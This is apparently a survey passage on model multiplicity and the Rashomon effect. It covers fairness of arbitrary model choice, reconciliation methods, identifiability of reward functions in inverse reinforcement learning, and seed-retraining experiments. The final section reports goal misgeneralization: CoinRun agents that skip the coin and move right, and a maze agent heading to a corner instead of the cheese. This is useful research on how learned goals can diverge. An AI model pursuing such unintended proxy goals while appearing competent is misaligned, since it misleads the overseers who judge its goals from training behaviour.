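### Do arbitrary decisions wrong people?

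Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted. The bank can't defend the rejection by saying its model is more accurate. Black and colleagues call this a "crisis in justifiability". They distinguish arbitrary choices, which nobody has thought about, from random choices, which an organization deliberately leaves to chance. A developer who deploys whichever model comes out of training has made an arbitrary choice.

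Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision does not usually wrong the person it affects. In their view, a rejected loan applicant's most plausible complaint is that the lender chose a method that serves the lender's own aims badly. But this would wrong the applicant only if lenders owed it to applicants to pursue their own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think they do. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the other candidates. Multiplicity seems to weaken the complaint further, because a lender who picks one of two equally accurate models isn't even being inefficient.

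Creel and Hellman do object when the same people are turned away everywhere. Over a third of Fortune 100 companies use the same automated system to screen job candidates. Such a system might reject every Williams College graduate who applied to any of those companies if the few in its training data happened to be poor employees. Different systems trained on the same data could have the same effect. Exclusion on that scale does serious harm, and an accidental pattern in the data doesn't justify it.

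Black and colleagues note that many legal scholars want protection against arbitrary algorithmic decisions even when no single system dominates. American credit law already requires lenders to explain why they turned an applicant down. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that a bank will find it harder to justify using a model that denies a loan if an equally accurate one would approve it. Creel and Hellman reply that explanations have other purposes, such as exposing racial discrimination or letting applicants correct false information, and that these don't require the lender's rule to be the best available.

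The two sides disagree mainly about loans and jobs, and are closer on the cases that researchers have measured. Creel and Hellman make an exception for criminal justice, where so much is at stake that the authorities have a duty to be accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients also have a right to consistent treatment, and that they can't give meaningful consent if their diagnosis depends on an arbitrary choice of model.

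### Choosing a fairer or simpler model

Rudin and colleagues write that the Rashomon effect "sparks both magic and consternation, but mostly magic". Having many equally accurate models lets a developer choose a simpler or fairer one. The Catalan study supports both claims. Its simple scoring systems had a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for a much more complex method based on boosted trees. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and the accuracy for those who didn't. Searching for fairer models reduced the largest gap in error rates between groups to about 5 percentage points on the test set, compared with 15 points for the tool in use.

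Black, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, want the law to require companies to search for less discriminatory models. A company defending a model with discriminatory effects would have to show that it had made a reasonable search. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that people who lose out when a company picks the fairer model have no grounds for complaint, since nobody is entitled to a particular model among equally accurate ones. The same reasoning weakens the complaint of the rejected borrower, who wasn't entitled to the more favourable model either.

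A fairness rule may leave many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues selected COMPAS models by how similar their accuracy was for African Americans and other groups, 102 models were still within 1% of the best on that measure. Having a choice of models also doesn't help a person whom every good model rejects. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Allocation Multiplicity* that structural biases can lead all the equally good models to rate some qualified people as risky.

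### Averaging, reconciling, abstaining and randomizing

One remedy is to average the scores of all the good models, or to take a vote among them. Averages are often more accurate than single models and vary less from one training run to the next. But *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* objects that the same problem may recur with averages, since many different ones may also fit the data equally well. An average of many models is also harder to explain to the person it affects.

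Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead edit the models' predictions until they agree. Their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, takes the two models that disagree most and finds the cases where one gives clearly higher scores than the other. It uses held-out data to check which model does worse on those cases, then shifts that model's scores towards the true outcomes and the average of all the models. It keeps the change only if the model's predictions improve, then moves on to other pairs. Another method corrects labels that the good models strongly contradict, and a third adjusts a model whose scores are usually too high or too low for similar people.

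The researchers tested these methods on four datasets, using the 25 best models from five kinds of algorithm. They counted two models as disagreeing about a person if their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. The accuracy figures in the table are percentage changes relative to averaging the 25 scores.

| Dataset | People | Disagreement after reconciliation | Accuracy after reconciliation | Accuracy with a random model for each person |
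|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 32,561 | −99.7% | +0.3% | −1.0% |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 6,172 | −99.8% | −0.7% | −3.3% |
| Folk Mobility (moving home) | 34,491 | −90.5% | +1.0% | −1.2% |
| Folk Travel (commuting time) | 88,071 | −96.1% | +2.6% | −4.2% |

Reconciliation almost eliminated disagreement at little or no cost in accuracy. It can't correct a mistake that all the models share, because it only looks at cases where they differ. The objection to averaging may apply here too, since a different set of 25 models might have settled on different predictions. (Haghighat and colleagues also report "ambiguity" and "discrepancy", but they redefine both as differences between scores, so their figures aren't comparable with those of Marx and colleagues.)

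Another option is selective classification, with a human expert deciding the cases on which the good models disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten networks that gave a diagnosis only if they were unanimous. This generally made the diagnoses more accurate and more consistent, but left some patients without one. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that if a system abstains whenever any near-optimal model disagrees with the baseline, the share of people it declines to classify equals the ambiguity, which would be 44% for the COMPAS rearrest data. Abstaining when models disagree also doesn't catch errors on which they are unanimous, as happened with some of the chest X-rays.

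A third remedy is to pick one of the good models at random for each person. If many lenders did this, an applicant would be less likely to be rejected by all of them, the harm that most concerns Creel and Hellman. They note that people often see lotteries as a prime example of fairness, though someone might still object to being denied something important for no reason. Singh and Castillo report that the people involved often dislike randomization. Randomization also reduced accuracy on all four datasets in the table.

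For decisions that punish people, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the good models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In their test, this rule had the highest balanced accuracy of the remedies they compared, which included averaging and random choice. It wrongly labelled 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend as likely to reoffend, compared with 43.0% for a typical single scoring model. But it missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0% for the single model.

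Taking the lowest score may have worked partly because of this dataset. About 55% of the training cases were people who reoffended, compared with 29% of the test cases, because the researchers could not yet confirm who had stayed out of prison after the more recent releases. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score partly corrects the overestimate. Singh and Castillo reply that any new tool would have the same gap in its training data, since it takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended.

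## Reward functions and goals that fit the same training: identifiability theorems

A developer has two kinds of evidence about which goals an agent has, the training reward and the agent's behaviour. Most of the relevant theorems come from inverse reinforcement learning, which studies how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Data identify a reward function if it is the only one that fits them, and identify it only partially if several fit. The theorems mostly assume unlimited data, so collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity they describe.

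### Three sets of reward functions

Three sets are easy to confuse. The *policy-equivalent rewards* have exactly the same optimal policies as the training reward. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which an observed policy is optimal. The *goals that fit the training reward* are those whose pursuit would earn close to the maximum score in training.

The literature has no standard definition of fit in this last sense. The one used here is a construction by analogy with version spaces: a goal stays on the list as long as any agent that pursued it well would have scored well in training. Let J(π) be the average training reward that policy π earns over the training distribution, and J* the highest average any policy can earn. A goal g fits the training reward within tolerance ε if

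J(π) ≥ J* − ε for every policy π that is optimal for g.

A weaker definition would require only that *some* policy optimal for g scores well. A constant goal, which gives every outcome the same value, would then fit any training, since every policy is optimal for it, including the one with the highest score. Under the stricter definition, a constant goal normally fails because policies with very low scores are also optimal for it.

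Suppose an agent can press button A, B or C. The training reward is 1 for A or B and 0 for C, and the trained agent always presses A.

| Value of A, B, C under the goal | Policy-equivalent to the training reward? | In the feasible set for "always A"? | Does some optimal policy get full marks? | Does every optimal policy get full marks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
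| 0, 1, 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 0 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | no | no | no |

The feasible reward set leaves out the goal that values only B, although an agent with that goal would have scored perfectly. It includes the goal that values A and C equally, although an agent with that goal might have pressed C and scored nothing. A developer who has both the scores and the agent can use both as evidence.

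The coloured crosses and rings from the candidate elimination example show how much the stricter definition excludes. The 28 hypotheses are now goals, so "red" means "touch a red object". The training room contains only a red cross on the right, and the agent gets the full reward for touching it. Eight of the conjunctions match this object. Every optimal policy for any of these eight goals touches the cross, so all eight fit. The other 20 goals, such as "blue" and "never", have no target in the room, so the stricter definition excludes them. The weaker definition would keep all 28 goals, because every policy is optimal for a goal with no target, including the policy of touching the cross.

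In a room with a blue cross on the right and a red ring on the left, three of the eight goals ("cross", "on the right" and "cross on the right") send the agent to the cross, and "red" sends it to the ring. With the goal "anything", it is indifferent between the two objects. The remaining three goals ("red cross", "red on the right" and "red cross on the right") give it no target. The eight goals fit the training equally well but lead to different behaviour here, though the count alone does not show which goal the agent is likely to have.

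### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gives an exact test for membership in the feasible reward set. It applies to environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 in every state. Let Pₐ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and let R be the list of rewards. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. An agent that always takes action 1 can expect a discounted total of

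V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

from each state, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to states with a higher V. The current state's reward plays no part, because the agent gets it whichever action it takes, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides. The condition is therefore

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

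where every entry of the resulting list must be at least zero.

Suppose there are two rooms, left and right, and the agent can go to either room from either one. It always goes right. The condition then reduces to R(right) ≥ R(left). Rewards of 0 for the left room and 1 for the right satisfy it, as do −3 and −1, or 5 and 5.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero for any environment and policy, so the zero reward always satisfies the condition. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, and *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers often use constant rewards to show that the problem is ill-posed. Ng and Russell respond by choosing a feasible reward that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives −1 for the left room and 1 for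 the right. That choice is an inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, since rewards of 0.9 for the left room and 1 for the right would explain the behaviour equally well.

Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and a single mistake can remove the true reward from the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no test of feasibility with a gap, which is the best total any policy could earn under a reward minus the total the demonstrator earns under it. If the best total is 10 and the demonstrator earns 9.5, the gap is 0.5. Keeping every reward with a gap below some tolerance gives a Rashomon set of rewards. The scale of the rewards matters because dividing a reward by 100 also divides its gap by 100, so any reward can pass if its numbers are small enough.

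The gap also helps with large problems. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can efficiently learn the whole feasible set when there are very many states, even if the rewards and transitions are linear combinations of known features. But their algorithm can estimate the gap for any given reward, and in the linear case the number of samples it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Similarly, Hirsh answered questions about a version space one at a time instead of storing the whole set.

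### Potential shaping

Some reward functions look different but lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ from R to

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose an agent gets 10 for reaching the exit of a building, has to go through a hall to get there, and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. The direct route takes two steps, so its discounted reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now give the hall a potential of 4 and every other place a potential of 0. Entering the hall earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and going from the hall to the exit earns 10 − 4 = 6. The discounted total is still 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9. An agent that enters the hall and goes back gains 3.6 and then loses 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so it can't collect the bonus by walking in and out.

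The same cancellation happens on any route. The agent gains each state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving, so over an endless sequence of steps only −Φ(starting state) is left. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping never changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping, multiplying by a positive number, or both can change which policy is best in some environment.

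No experiment with the same discount factor could distinguish the agent with the shaped reward from one that cares only about the exit, although someone reading the shaped formula might conclude that the first agent values being in the hall. A list of possible goals can therefore safely treat the two goals as one.

Many more changes to the reward function are harmless if the environment is fixed. In the two-room example, any two rewards work as long as the right room has the higher one. These additional changes are the ones that cause problems when the environment changes.

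### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out the most a learner could discover about the reward function from different kinds of data when the environment is known. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a transition is one step of it. The entries below describe what the learner could not determine even with unlimited data.

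| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that sometimes takes each of the optimal actions | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A policy that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, at known rates | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
| The total reward of each complete trajectory | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards in places the agent can't reach |
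| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and rewards in places the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of trajectories | The scale of the rewards, the rewards of impossible transitions and, in some environments, much more |

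Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate carries information. In the standard model, a person chooses between two trajectories with total rewards G₁ and G₂, and prefers the second with probability

e^G₂ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂).

If the probability of preferring one option to another is a logistic function of the difference in total reward, a 73% preference means the preferred option's total is higher by 1, and an 88% preference means it is higher by 2. A person who never made a mistake would prefer that option 100% of the time in both cases, so their choices wouldn't show the size of the difference. Inferring the size from people's mistakes requires knowing the exact form of the noise, and human errors are unlikely to follow this formula perfectly.

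The size of the difference between rewards matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose that in a one-move game a player can take a prize worth 1 or toss a fair coin that pays a big prize on heads and nothing on tails. If the big prize is worth 3, the toss is worth 1.5 on average and the player should gamble. If the big prize is worth 1.5, the toss is worth only 0.75 on average and the player should take the sure prize. The three outcomes rank in the same order in both cases, so error-free comparisons of outcomes can't show whether to gamble.

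Skalse and colleagues find that, with most of the other kinds of data, the ambiguity does no harm in the environment that supplied the data, because every reward that fits leads to a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

This ambiguity causes much bigger problems if the environment changes. Suppose that pulling a lever sends a robot to the kitchen or the garage with equal probability, and the learner finds out that pulling it is worth 2 on average. The kitchen and the garage could be worth 4 and 0, or 0 and 4, or 1,000 and −996. The difference doesn't matter while the odds stay equal, but if someone rewires the lever so that it always leads to the kitchen, pulling it could be worth any amount.

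Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for data based on a policy or on the values of its actions. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose consequences have changed in a new environment, some reward function gives exactly those averages and still fits all the original data. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, this particular freedom disappears.

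Combining different kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity. Data on the long-run value of each action rule out potential shaping but do not show how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. The total rewards of complete trajectories do show this but leave some potential shaping possible, so both kinds of data together leave fewer candidate reward functions than either alone. In a fixed environment, however, most kinds of data seem to leave the same ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments.

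### Acting well when several rewards remain

A designer may not need to find the true reward if a system can act acceptably under all the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took this approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their agent treats the reward that its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

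P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × J),

where J is the true reward that an agent earns in training by pursuing the written one, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer wrote a reward for touching red objects and had only the room with the red cross in mind. Pursuing "red" in that room satisfies all eight goals. If the goals were equally probable to begin with, they still are, so the agent has no reason to take the word "red" literally. In the room with the blue cross and the red ring, neither object satisfies all eight goals, and a cautious agent could leave both alone and ask. In the paper's main example, the designer writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt but never thinks about lava. The agent is therefore very uncertain about the value of lava, and it goes around the lava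 when it plans for bad cases.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use each piece of feedback, such as "this policy is optimal" or "this trajectory is at least as good as that one", to define a feasible set of rewards, without using probabilities. The learner keeps the rewards that lie in all of these sets and makes the choice whose worst loss over them is smallest. Most existing methods instead pick one reward that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one.

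In their example, Alice values the balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate how much more she would value a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrow it to between −0.62 and 1.02, so the learner can't tell which policy Alice prefers. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.20, which is wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could be wrong by 1.64.

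A designer can use the worst-case error to judge whether the feedback is good enough for the task. If an error of 0.82 is too large, the designer needs more feedback. The safest choice may be a reward that does not fit the data. For example, if the only candidates for a number were 0 and 1, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error would be 0.5, which is neither of them.

These methods are for a designer who still controls how the system will act. They don't show which candidate goal an already trained agent has.

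### Version spaces of rewards

Caution can also leave a system with no acceptable choice. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that must select an acceptable response from several that a language model generates for a prompt. Each training example consists of a prompt, some responses, and a label marking each response as acceptable or not. The version space contains every reward function in the chosen class that agrees with all these labels.

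For a new prompt, the learner also discards any reward function that rejects every candidate response, because with enough candidates at least one is very probably acceptable. If the model produces an acceptable response 20% of the time, 19 candidates are enough for the paper's guarantee at an overall error rate of 5%.

The cautious rule is to select a response that every remaining reward function accepts. This works if, for example, the responses have a known order of quality and only the cut-off is uncertain, since the best candidate must then be acceptable. But suppose there are two possible responses, A and B. For every prompt except one, A is acceptable and B may or may not be. For the exception, which is unknown, B is acceptable and A may or may not be. When both are candidates for a new prompt, some of the remaining reward functions accept only A and others only B, so the cautious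 rule selects nothing, even though a learner that always selected A would be wrong about at most one prompt.

Hanneke and colleagues solve the problem with a tournament. The learner trains a program to pick the acceptable response from a pair that contains exactly one, then uses it to compare every pair of candidates. If there are five unacceptable candidates and the program makes no errors on mixed pairs, each acceptable response wins at least five comparisons, while an unacceptable one can beat only the other four, so the response with the most wins is acceptable. The learner doesn't need to determine whether both responses in a pair are acceptable, so it can succeed with classes of rewards that are too rich to learn in full.

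The paper defines the *alignment dimension* of a class as the largest number of response pairs for which the class allows every way of choosing one response in each pair as the acceptable one. Learning is possible exactly when this number is finite. As with Haussler's bounds, the guarantee covers new prompts from the training distribution. A selective classifier would have abstained on the choice between A and B.

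### Environments and questions that shrink the set

A developer can watch a trained agent in a new environment to find out which goal it has, but some environments are much more informative than others. If the agent touches the cross in the room with the blue cross and the red ring, this rules out only "red". The goal "anything" permits touching the cross, and the three goals without a target permit any behaviour.

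Better tests are possible if touching an object takes a little effort, so that an agent without a target leaves everything alone. If a room contains only a blue cross on the right, the agent will touch it only if its goal does not require red. In the same way, a red ring on the right tests whether the goal requires a cross, and a red cross on the left tests whether it requires the right-hand side. These three rooms are enough to identify any of the eight goals. Two yes-or-no tests could not be enough, since they have only four possible combinations of results.

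*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an experimenter can recover an agent's reward function as fully as is theoretically possible by watching it act optimally in a logarithmic number of environments. The experimenter must be free to choose how actions lead from state to state in each environment. Even then, no experiment can reveal the reward's scale. An experimenter limited to a given set of environments can pick the one that is expected to be most informative at each step, and will do nearly as well as with the best possible selection.

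Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, similarly conclude that if an agent's policy includes some randomness, observing the agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about its reward. Changing the environment can help even though potential shaping is harmless in every environment, because Cao and colleagues consider only rewards that depend on the state and the action, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With such rewards, a shaping bonus for where an action leads must be averaged over the action's possible results, and that average is correct only for the original environment. If the results change, the bonus no longer cancels out and the agent's behaviour reveals it.

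All these methods assume a known relation between reward and behaviour, such as perfect optimality. Skalse and Abate point out that simple models of this relation never describe people exactly. A wrong model can rule out the true reward, just as a wrong label can rule out the true hypothesis in a version space.

A researcher can also question a person whose preferences the system is meant to follow. Sadigh and colleagues do this in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), using simulated driving. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The program shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. Each answer makes part of the space of possible weights improbable. The program looks for the question expected to remove the largest volume of this space if the person gives the less informative answer.

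With two features and error-free answers, this amounts to a search around a circle. Only the ratio and signs of the weights affect the choice, so each candidate is a direction, and the candidates initially cover 360 degrees. A line through the centre separates the directions that favour one trajectory from those that favour the other. The first answer leaves 180 degrees, and each well-chosen question after that halves what remains, so ten answers leave about a third of a degree. If the line misses the remaining range, the answer rules out no candidates. Query by committee relies on similar halving. In practice, the program can't always ask a question that halves the range, because both trajectories must be ones a real car could follow.

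### When an observer can rule out an action

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment, because its behaviour also depends on its internal model of the world, and several such models may fit its training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can still infer.

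They assume that the agent chooses the action with the best expected result according to its model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment. The observer also knows these effects. In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B so that as many patients as possible recover. There are five equally common types of patient, and blood pressure has two levels.

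| Patient type | Blood pressure level | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Treatment B is better in training, with a recovery rate of 60% compared with 40% for A. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. Types 1 and 4 were already at that level, so the observer knows what each treatment does for them. Nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 at level 1.

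In one model that fits all the training data, B would now cure types 3 and 5 as well as 1 and 4, and A would cure only type 4. An agent with this model would choose B, expecting 80% to recover instead of 20%. In another model, A would cure everyone except type 1, and B would cure only types 1 and 4. An agent with that model would choose A, expecting 80% to recover instead of 40%. Both agents have the same goal and behave identically in training.

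The theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an action when a change fixes some variable at a known value. For this example, let a be the share of all patients who were at level 1 in training and recovered with A, let b be the corresponding share for B, and let u be the share who were not at level 1. The observer can rule out A if and only if

b > a + u.

The left-hand side is the worst possible result for B, with no recoveries among the patients never seen at level 1. The right-hand side is the best possible result for A, where all of those patients recover. Here b is 0.4, a is 0.2 and u is 0.6, so the condition fails because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. The corresponding condition for ruling out B, 0.2 > 0.4 + 0.6, also fails. If 90% of patients had been at level 1 in training, with b at 0.7 and a at 0.3, the observer could have ruled out A, since 0.7 exceeds 0.3 + 0.1.

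An observer can therefore make firm predictions when the new conditions were already common in training. When the condition fails for every pair of actions, better analysis of the same data won't help, because models with opposite preferences fit it. Data from further environments can help, and Bellot and colleagues show how to combine them to tighten the limits. But if observers know only that some variable will behave differently, and not how, they can't rule out any action, whatever the training data.

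The limits also widen if the agent's model is slightly wrong about the training environment. With an accurate model, the agent's expected advantage from B over A could be as low as −0.4, and from A over B as low as −0.8. If the model's probabilities can be off by a total of 0.1, these limits become −0.55 and −0.88.

So far the observer has known the agent's goal. Suppose instead that the agent learned to pursue a substitute goal that coincides with real recovery in at least 90% of the cases where a patient at level 1 recovers. The limits are then −0.64 and −0.82. Even at 100%, the limit for B would be −0.6 rather than −0.4, because the substitute might also count some patients who did not recover as successes. If nothing is known about how the substitute relates to recovery, both limits fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the agent's behaviour in training rules out neither treatment.

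## Retraining experiments: networks and agents that match in training and differ elsewhere

The identifiability theorems show which goals could explain an agent's training, but not whether training ever produces agents with different goals. To find out, researchers repeat the training and compare the results.

The researchers keep the data, the network design and the training method fixed, and change only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines every random choice the training program makes, including the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers then check that the trained copies score about equally well on held-out data, and test them on inputs unlike those in training. Since only the seed has changed, any difference between the copies is due to chance.

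### Networks that match on held-out data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues popularized the term "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return models that are equally good on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics.

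In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentences. The researchers then swapped subjects and objects to test whether each copy could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on these sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

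A seed controls several sources of randomness at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of them: the initial weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. For each of five datasets, including spoken letters, handwritten digits and small photographs, they trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of the three varied, and other pools in which all three did. They kept the networks whose test accuracy came within a tolerance of the pool's best, ranging from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, and counted the test cases on which any two of these networks disagreed.

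On the three datasets without images, varying the initial weights generally gave the smallest empirical Rashomon sets but often the most disagreement. This is surprising because adding a network to a set can never reduce the number of cases on which some pair disagrees, so larger sets would be expected to show more disagreement.

The sets are small partly because of how the researchers defined them. For the spoken letters, in one training setup, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points when the initial weights varied and 0.9 when dropout varied, with almost the same average. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 100 networks is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With a tolerance of 3 points, about 27 of the 100 networks with varied initial weights would then qualify, compared with about 80 of the 100 with varied dropout. The number of near-optimal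 networks that retraining finds is therefore a poor guide to how much they differ.

When all three sources of randomness varied together, the sets were usually about as large as when only the initial weights varied. Copies of a pretrained model such as BERT share nearly all their initial weights, so experiments on them may underestimate how much networks trained from scratch differ.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied language models trained from scratch with five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart two models' probabilities were at each stage of training.

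For the first 16 training steps, the models gave every token about the same probability. By step 256, they had learned how common each token is, regardless of context, and agreed closely. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and quickly grew apart, even though every model was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

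Models with different seeds agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They differed more on rare tokens after training than before it. Fehlauer and colleagues measured disagreement on ordinary English text similar to the training data, not on unusual inputs, but the models still differed most where they had seen the fewest examples. The larger models came to agree faster, which suggests that scale reduces this kind of multiplicity, but the largest model in the study is tiny by current standards.

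### Taxi policies that behave identically until the task gets longer

An agent's choices affect which situations it meets next, so two policies can behave alike in one task and get very different results in another. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They first calculated an optimal policy for completing five jobs, then trained 100 networks, each with a different seed, to copy that policy's action in every state.

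New passengers appear at random places, so a few test drives can't show whether two policies are the same. Gross and colleagues used a model checker, a program that follows a policy through every state it can reach and calculates the exact probability of each outcome. The 100 policies fell into 10 groups, and those within a group behaved identically. The largest group contained 82 policies, which all completed five jobs with certainty. The other 18 sometimes or always failed.

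The 82 policies still differed internally. Gross and colleagues ranked the ten inputs by how strongly a small change in each affected a network's output. The fuel level ranked second in some networks, and the taxi's horizontal position ranked second in others. They define a Rashomon set as policies that behave identically but have different rankings. This is stricter than the usual definition because it allows no tolerance for differences in behavior.

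They took five such policies and increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all of them.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

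With seven jobs, success ranged from 0% to 100%. The policies had behaved identically with five jobs, so no behavioural test with five jobs could have predicted the difference.

The majority vote did better than a typical member up to seven jobs, but no better than policy 2. Gross and colleagues also let a model checker choose, at each step, any action that at least one of the five policies recommended. It could then complete even ten jobs with certainty, but finding this solution required full knowledge of the environment.

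These results don't show that the policies had different goals. A policy that fails on its eighth job may have the right goal but lack the skill to achieve it. The number of completed jobs is one of each network's inputs, so longer tasks probably produced values that didn't occur in training. The researchers also tested only five of the 82 policies, which is too few to show how common each outcome is.

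### Competent agents with the wrong goal

To show that an agent has the wrong goal, an experiment has to rule out incompetence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game similar to the earlier coin example. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

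Learning to "go to the end" could mean learning to move right or learning to reach the wall. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 test runs and went straight through every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed through. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to the estimate. So the agent's policy and critic fitted different unintended goals. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the wall.

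In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. A third agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape. The reward didn't determine which choice was correct, because gems and red lines never appeared in training.

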